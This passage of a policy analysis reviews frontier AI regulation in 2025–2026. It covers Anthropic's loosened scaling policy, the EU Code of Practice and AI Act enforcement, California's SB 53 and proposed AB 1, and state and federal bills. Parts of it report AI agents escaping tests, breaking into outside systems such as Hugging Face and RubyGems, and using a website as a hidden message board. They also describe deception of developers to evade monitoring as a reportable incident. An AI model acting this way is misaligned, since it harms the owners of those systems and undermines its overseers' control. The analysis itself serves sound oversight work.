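Both episodes took place before the new transparency laws applied. Google has since published cards even for small models, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) contains more information than its predecessors. By then the EU's obligations had taken effect and California had enacted its law, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from public criticism.

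### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally contained a promise that could have been far more burdensome than writing a report. The 2023 text, quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability before the matching safeguards are ready.

The policy probably affected how the company worked. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing staff to develop better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, part of the ASL-3 protections that the company activated in May 2025. But Anthropic is judging its own policy, and its biological weapons filters did not run on its contractors' traffic.

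Anthropic had also been loosening the policy for some time. In October 2024 it admitted completing one round of tests three days late, and extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. The original policy had allowed weaker safeguards only in an extreme emergency, but the new version allowed them if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to the risk.

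On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause. It explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore withdrew the commitment in anticipation of this situation, before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

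Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and thought it better for the company to say so than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic's models were close to one of these thresholds when the company rewrote the policy. If a model could do all the work of a junior researcher, the old policy required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but conceded that this was becoming harder to establish. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. The new policy replaced the threshold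 with a higher one, based on AI doubling the pace of progress, and dropped the requirement.

In return, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models used only internally, and a list of safety goals against which it would publicly grade itself. It kept its existing safeguards but made protection against theft by governments a recommendation for the whole industry. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting. According to Kahn and Nolan, OpenAI had already loosened its framework in April 2025, when it said it would consider releasing a model with "critical" risks if a competitor had released a similar one.

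Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The July 2026 version of its policy still commits it to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own fall short. Both conditions depend on facts about competitors that those companies mostly keep secret, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either applies.

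## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because no regulator could enforce it. The European Union's AI Act gave a regulator power over some of the same matters. Since August 2025, the Act has imposed legal duties on any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks.

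### How the Act and the Code fit together

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these providers must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

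The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. The European Commission therefore appointed independent experts to draft a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. According to the Commission, the Code's chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and its Safety and Security chapter to Article 55.

Signing the Code is voluntary. If companies sign and follow it, regulators presume that they comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that companies may also comply in other ways. A company that does not sign therefore still has every duty in the Act, but must show the regulator that its own methods are good enough.

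### Which models the safety chapter covers

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeded 10^25 operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's safety and security chapter and an accompanying statement in which the drafters discuss this threshold. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter, because the Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most capable models of the day. The threshold covered only a handful of models when the Act passed, but the drafters cite estimates that it will cover hundreds within a few years. They urged the Commission to update it, or to give companies a quick way to show that a model above it is not at the frontier.

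### The framework and the decision to proceed

A company that signs the chapter must write a frontier AI framework. For each type of risk, it normally defines tiers by what a model can do and describes the safeguards each tier would require. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, and the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. It must use tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control.

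The company must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of adopting it. It must also review the framework at least once a year and record any failure to follow it.

Under the chapter, signers also commit to develop, release or use a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. They must allow a safety margin in case their tests missed something or a safeguard fails. If the risks are not acceptable, signers must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding, and hold back or withdraw the model if necessary.

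This resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic removed from its policy in February 2026, about seven months after it agreed to sign the Code. But each company decides what counts as acceptable, so it could relax its criteria instead of pausing. The Code makes this harder to do quietly, because the company must explain every change to its framework in a log the AI Office can read.

### The model report

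Before releasing a model, a signer must also prepare a Model Report for the AI Office that explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would make that explanation no longer hold. The report must include all test results that help in understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random samples make it harder for a company to show only flattering examples, but the company still runs the tests itself, without independent rechecks like those in Gujarat.

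The report must describe how the company uses the model to develop or oversee other models, and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. This gives the AI Office some information about internal deployment, but the company only has to report on models it is going to release.

A company should send the AI Office its report by the day it releases the model. The Office can give a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days, roughly the time Google took to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the company must immediately send an interim report justifying the release. It must usually update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

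The public sees much less, because the chapter requires companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where necessary. Outsiders therefore still depend largely on system cards and cannot check whether the confidential reports are any better.

### External evaluation and its exceptions

Signers must have independent outside experts test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside tests if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and could not find one. In both cases, they must justify the omission in the Model Report.

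The exception for companies that cannot find an evaluator could matter a lot, because few organisations can do this work and the standard for "qualified" is still developing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on the subject. The developer also chooses its own evaluator, much as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors under the old system, but must explain the choice to the AI Office.

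After releasing a model, signers must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to it, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. This includes the version with the fewest safeguards and the model's written reasoning, where these exist. Signers may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. They can normally delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days. These protections are stronger than those in a voluntary arrangement that lets the developer end access at any time.

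### Deadlines for serious incidents

The time allowed for a first report depends on the harm, and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
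| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model was involved. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of resolving it.

These deadlines put little pressure on a company that is slow to notice an incident. Anthropic did not discover its January 2026 break-in until August, so the five-day deadline could not have started running before then. The Code requires signers to look for incidents but sets no deadline for finding them.

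The Act also exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market. MLex (2026) reports that this exemption does not cover real-world testing, but that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a closed test and reaches real systems. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, but that companies may not have to report future incidents. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release, so its signers have promised to report some incidents that the Act may not cover. It is uncertain whether the AI Office could punish them for breaking that promise.

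OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found in September 2026 that the company had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that the company could not confirm the claim about the flaw. OpenAI had also not reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift message board.

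OpenAI may not have broken the law, because the Act does not say exactly how bad an incident must be to count as serious. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading the reporting duty narrowly. In mid-September, shortly after the Commission warned developers to take reporting seriously, OpenAI announced an internal procedure for reporting incidents faster. The warning may have contributed, as may the researchers' public account of the RubyGems incident, published a few days before the announcement.

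### What the AI Office can do and has done

The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models for the first year. Its powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) describes them by article. The AI Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order a company to take corrective measures (Article 93), and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

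The EU kept to this date even though it postponed other parts of the Act. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, delayed the rules for certain "high-risk" AI systems until December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products until August 2028. Neither delay affects frontier developers' duties as makers of general-purpose models.

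Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. His firm represents model providers in dealings with regulators, and he describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the requests covered protection against theft of a model by people or AI (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The requests also covered how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outside safety advice and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission did not send the safety questions to every developer because it had already been in close contact with some.

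Separate questions about copyright went to more than 30 developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one, and then a fine if it still does not reply.

The AI Office has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic more closely since their models broke into outside systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the AI Office considered the documents both companies had already volunteered insufficient. The Commission has since confirmed that it sent requests to both companies. According to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. The panel, a group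 of independent experts appointed in June 2026, contributed some of the questions.

The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The Code's drafters had called for a dedicated whistleblower channel in 2025. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, with higher pay and faster hiring, because the unit has to compete for experts with the companies it supervises.

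By late November, the only publicly known enforcement was requests for information. Several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU in an open letter to use its stronger powers where necessary (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They also wanted it to become able to check companies' claims, for example about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties rely on what developers declare about themselves. Requests for information also rely on developers' own statements when the AI Office cannot verify the answers.

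### Industry's objections and the drafters' reply

Most large developers signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, though Google warned that the rules could slow approvals and expose trade secrets. xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained that other parts of the Code would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. That same month, more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay to important parts of the Act, which they considered too complex.

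The drafters published their statement about a week before Meta's refusal. The statement does not discuss the cost of complying, but the chapter allows smaller companies to write less detailed reports and lets any company reuse earlier assessments that are still valid. To address legal uncertainty, the drafters asked the Commission to clarify which models the duties cover, issue continuing guidance and review the chapter regularly, for example every two years.

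Cost is not a convincing reason for a company of Meta's size to refuse to sign. The objection about uncertainty is stronger, since the chapter repeatedly requires "state-of-the-art" methods and experts disagree about what those are. But refusing to sign does not make the law any clearer. Meta still has to follow Article 55, which is vaguer than the Code, and it gave up the presumption of compliance that signing would have brought.

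### Did companies that signed behave differently?

Any safety comparison between signatories and non-signatories depends largely on Meta, because xAI signed the safety chapter. Companies chose whether to sign, so a difference between the two groups might have existed before anyone signed. The Act also applies to Meta, so a comparison can show at most what effect signing had beyond that of the law.

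Companies that signed the Code do not clearly disclose more to the public than those that did not. Mistral, a signer, saw its score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index fall by more than that of Meta, which had not signed. Wan and colleagues believe that the Code was too recent to have changed how much companies disclosed. But they see signs that it affected what companies chose to disclose, though one of the index's leaders also helped to write the Code. The index is a poor test of the Code's effect because it scores what companies publish, while the Code's most detailed documents go to the AI Office.

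The pattern is no clearer for external testing. Meta, which did not sign the Code, took part in METR's pilot assessment alongside three companies that did, so signing was not necessary for this kind of cooperation. Such cooperation also goes beyond what the Code requires for models that are never released. California's transparency law applies to large developers whether or not they signed the Code, so it may have made their practices more alike.

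Signing the code did not protect companies from scrutiny. The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about their incidents in more detail than it questioned any other developer publicly known to have received its requests. The incidents explain this better than the companies' decision to sign.

Release dates in Europe already differed from those elsewhere before the Code. In July 2024, Meta announced that it would not release its next image-processing Llama models in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. That December, OpenAI, which later signed the Code, launched its video generator Sora without making it available in the EU or the UK. The Code was not yet final, so it cannot have caused either decision, although the companies may have been anticipating the Act. Data protection law is another possible reason, and could explain why OpenAI also left out the UK,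 which has kept rules much like the EU's.

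## California's frontier AI transparency law and its proposed successor

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all based in California, which has its own law for them. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill that included baseline safety standards and a "kill switch" for dangerous models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*. The group favoured disclosure, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on its advice. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

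### Which companies and risks the law covers

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) explains that a frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

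The revenue test spares start-ups the heavier paperwork. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, since a young company can train a very capable model with investors' money before it has many customers. The compute threshold is also weak, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use in training. In practice each company decides for itself whether the law covers it, though this matters little for the largest ones, whose best models almost certainly exceed the threshold.

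The law deals only with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition would not cover a chatbot that encouraged a hundred people to harm themselves in separate conversations.

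### What developers must do

A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risk, when it applies safeguards, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights. It must also cover internal deployment, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. The company must review the framework every year, and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

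*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out that a company only has to describe how it "approaches" these matters. The EU's Code of Practice requires signers to judge a model's risks acceptable before they proceed, but SB 53 does not. A company with a lax framework would comply as long as it followed it.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers basics such as the release date, the intended uses and how to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

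These rules close two of the gaps in the earlier voluntary promises. Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks late, which the rules would forbid for any model above the compute threshold. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. That reason would not be enough under SB 53, which measures a model against a fixed amount of computing power rather than against the company's best model.

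Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells the office it has chosen another reasonable schedule. They are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists and researchers cannot use that law to obtain them.

Any frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident must report it to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

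- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

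Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers, but nobody is hurt. The developer would have to report this only if the agent had deceived the developer in a way that showed catastrophic risk had materially increased. The developer makes that judgement first. The EU's Code, by contrast, requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

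SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith are exempt. The ban extends beyond the required documents, so a statement in a blog post or an interview could violate it.

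Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

### Two hypothetical companies

A hypothetical start-up, Aster, trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and used another 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune it. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so Aster is a frontier developer even though neither stage alone crossed the threshold. Its revenue last year was $200 million. A second hypothetical company, Birch, trained its model with 5 × 10^26 operations and had revenue of $50 billion.

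| Duty under SB 53 | Aster | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Include summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal deployment | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
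| Not retaliate against protected whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | No | Yes |
| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The last row is surprising because Aster has duties under the law, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. If a conglomerate with revenue above $500 million bought a controlling stake in Aster, the start-up would probably count as large, because the law combines the revenue of affiliates.

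California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Birch earns in about ten and a half minutes. Even for a company that only just reaches the $500 million revenue threshold, that is less than a day's revenue. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for Birch. To match that, California would need to prove 1,500 violations, each fined at the maximum.

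A company the size of Birch would save more than $1 million by skipping an expensive safeguard, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter it. A lawsuit could do more harm in other ways, for example by exposing internal documents or worrying customers. But only the state's attorney general can sue, so the threat depends on how that office uses its time.

### The dispute over whistleblowers

Employees may know of dangers that their company has left out of its reports. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against protected employees who report certain dangers or violations of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company and keep them informed of its response. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

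Critics argue that late amendments greatly weakened SB 53's whistleblower protections. The bill began as a smaller measure about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. According to Bennett (2025), in *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)*, it protected contractors as well as employees in July 2025. By September, the bill had grown into a transparency law and changed in response to opposition, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as protecting only employees. The final text narrows this further, to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

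SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out many people who could come across a serious problem. An engineer who runs data centres and finds evidence of a hidden break-in would not qualify, nor would contractors who rate a model's answers. An employee who does qualify must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, so the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries applies here too.

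The criticism is slightly overstated. California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. SB 53 adds protection for reporting dangers that may be legal, and the safety staff it covers are the most likely to recognise them. Its limited coverage matters most for contractors and for employees in other departments who see something dangerous that breaks no law.

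### The first year

The leading developers already had frontier AI frameworks when SB 53 passed, so the law's main effect on these documents was to make them binding. This gives companies a reason to be careful about what they promise in them. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and described its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Two months later it removed the promise to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it did not treat as its legal framework. A company with two such documents can put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one, where the state cannot enforce them.

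In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent allegation of a breach. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as having "high" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework and might also have made misleading statements about it.

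OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. It called its framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity capability with the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

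The Midas Project has the stronger argument about the text, because a company should not be able to add a condition to its published promise after a release. OpenAI may still have judged the model's abilities correctly, so the allegation does not establish that the release was dangerous. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting the passage before the release and publishing its reasons. SB 53 therefore makes companies keep their frameworks consistent with their conduct, but they can do this by weakening the frameworks.

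No private group can sue to enforce SB 53. Neither Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), an article on the law's first year, nor legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's argument for replacing it mentions a fine or a lawsuit under the law. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, is now sponsoring a bill to strengthen the law, so his office evidently considers its current powers too weak.

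The public has little official evidence yet. The Office of Emergency Services has until January 1, 2027 to begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries of critical safety incidents, and the attorney general will begin similar reports on whistleblowers' disclosures. There are so few companies that readers could often guess which one was involved, so the state may have to leave out important details to keep the reports anonymous, which would make them less useful.

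Ziosi and colleagues, in their Carnegie report, regard SB 53 as a critical first step. The law trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, and gives the state some means of checking their claims. But Ziosi and colleagues say California must also build its capacity for evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. In their view, the state still has to make good decisions about basic matters such as how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. One member of the writing group now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and one of the advisers at OpenAI, all of which have a stake in the result.

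### New York and Illinois

According to Lost Coast Outpost, New York and Illinois used SB 53 as a blueprint for their own laws. They did so before anyone could know how well the California law worked. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, all of which rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

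New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill than California's SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) contrasts SB 53 with that version of the RAISE Act, which required reasonable safeguards and prohibited companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. The state could have acted against a company with poor safeguards even if the company had described them honestly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law, and the rewrite removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

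The New York law still differs from California's in a few ways. Companies have 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. The state will create a dedicated oversight office within its Department of Financial Services, and a repeat violation can cost up to $3 million. These provisions take effect in January 2027, so they cannot explain what developers did in 2026.

Because the three laws are similar, developers can largely use one framework to comply with all of them, which limits their costs. But if New York had kept its original standard, researchers could have compared how developers behaved under the two approaches, at least for models released in one state before the other.

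### California reconsiders

In September 2026, amid alarm over AI agents that had broken into outside systems, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The state's Government Operations Agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official. The agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18.

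The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations. Under these recommendations, the state, rather than companies, would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting a model down. The state would have the power to cap recursive self-improvement and, in an emergency, to order an immediate shutdown.

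California law already supports some outside checks. Newsom had recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. His September order told agencies to implement both faster. Without enough qualified auditors, a requirement for independent testing would have the same problem as the EU's Code, which excuses companies that cannot find an evaluator.

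The report departs clearly from the approach Newsom chose in 2025, although he maintains that his 2024 veto was "the right decision at the time". His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using the powers he already had.

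### What AB 1 would change

On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would rewrite SB 53. She chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, which examined SB 53 in 2025. In *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), she argues that the public learned about the year's loss-of-control incidents mostly because companies chose to report them. It remains unclear whether SB 53 required companies to report any of those incidents, even OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

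| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Test for a large developer | Revenue above $500 million a year | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Human harm that counts as catastrophic | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | One death or serious injury |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 24 hours |
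| Deadline when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Outside oversight | Company describes its own use of evaluators | State assigns embedded evaluators to large developers |
| Emergency orders | None | State can suspend training, use or release |

The new test for a large developer is based on spending, which fixes the problem with revenue. If Aster spent $150 million a year on frontier research, it would be a large developer under AB 1 despite its modest sales. The lower compute threshold matches the EU's and could also come to cover many models that are not at the frontier. This matters less in AB 1 because the spending test would confine the strictest duties to companies that can afford them.

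The proposed change to the definition of catastrophic risk is harder to assess. It would improve incident reporting, because a rule meant to give early warning should not wait for more than 50 casualties. But companies also use the definition in their frameworks and risk assessments. If a single serious injury counts as a catastrophe, they may have to divert time from the worst cases to comparatively ordinary accidents. Legislators could avoid this by setting a low threshold for reporting incidents and a higher one for the framework.

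According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis by a strong supporter of AB 1, the bill would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk in itself. A developer would therefore have to consider what its models do in the company's own research, as well as how customers might misuse them. It would also have to assess every frontier model before using it internally. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they review risks before extensive internal use, but lets them decide what the review covers.

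The largest change in AB 1 is the use of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Under SB 53, the state receives summaries written by the company and cannot easily tell what is missing. A few developers have tried embedded evaluators voluntarily, but AB 1 would have the state assign them. The experiment in Gujarat supports state assignment, though the auditors there also had fixed fees and faced random rechecks.

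AB 1 would also let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), these orders could suspend a model's training, use or release. The office could also order a company to disclose information about an incident. This is the change in the bill most likely to directly affect decisions about training and release, because a company would have to obey an order whether or not its own framework called for a pause. The power would work only if officials could recognise an emergency in time and understood the systems well enough to give a useful order. SB 53 gave them little of the information they would need, which is one reason to combine the emergency powers with faster reports and on-site evaluators.

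The bill implies that SB 53 is inadequate, but it comes from people who wanted stronger rules. Its sponsors are Bonta, Encode and the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project told CalMatters that SB 53 "may have made Californians somewhat safer, but certainly not safe". Wiener also wants to amend his own law to cover more companies. Some employees of frontier developers have welcomed the bill too, speaking for themselves and not for their companies. Mowshowitz lists Jason Wolfe of OpenAI as a supporter and reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will back it.

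Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 before the state had published its first summary of incidents, and her case for it rests mainly on events that companies disclosed outside the SB 53 system. Supporters of SB 53 could argue that it was meant to produce evidence for later laws and that AB 1 shows this happening, but the timing does not fit that account well. The first year did provide evidence about SB 53 itself, above all that its definition of an incident was too narrow.

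AB 1 is still a proposal, and the legislature will take it up in January. Newsom planned an executive order to start the administrative work on such bills before they pass.

### The draft federal law

Congress could preempt much of this state legislation. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, the act would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban would likely cover SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, as well as AB 1 if it passed.

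In place of state rules, the federal draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would also face audits twice a year. California's current law, SB 53, requires no audits, so the federal draft is stricter on this point and is not simply deregulation.

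Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) reports that the proposal's sponsors argue for a single national framework that would protect Americans while keeping the United States ahead in AI. There is a good case for this because a company trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so a Californian order to stop training would affect users in every other state, whose voters have no say in California's laws. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and national laboratories that can help assess threats from weapons and cyberattacks.

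The common complaint about a patchwork of state laws is less persuasive, at least for catastrophic risk, because the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois are so similar that complying with all three costs little more than complying with one. AB 1 would strengthen the complaint by adding requirements in California that the other two states do not have.

Tech Times reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

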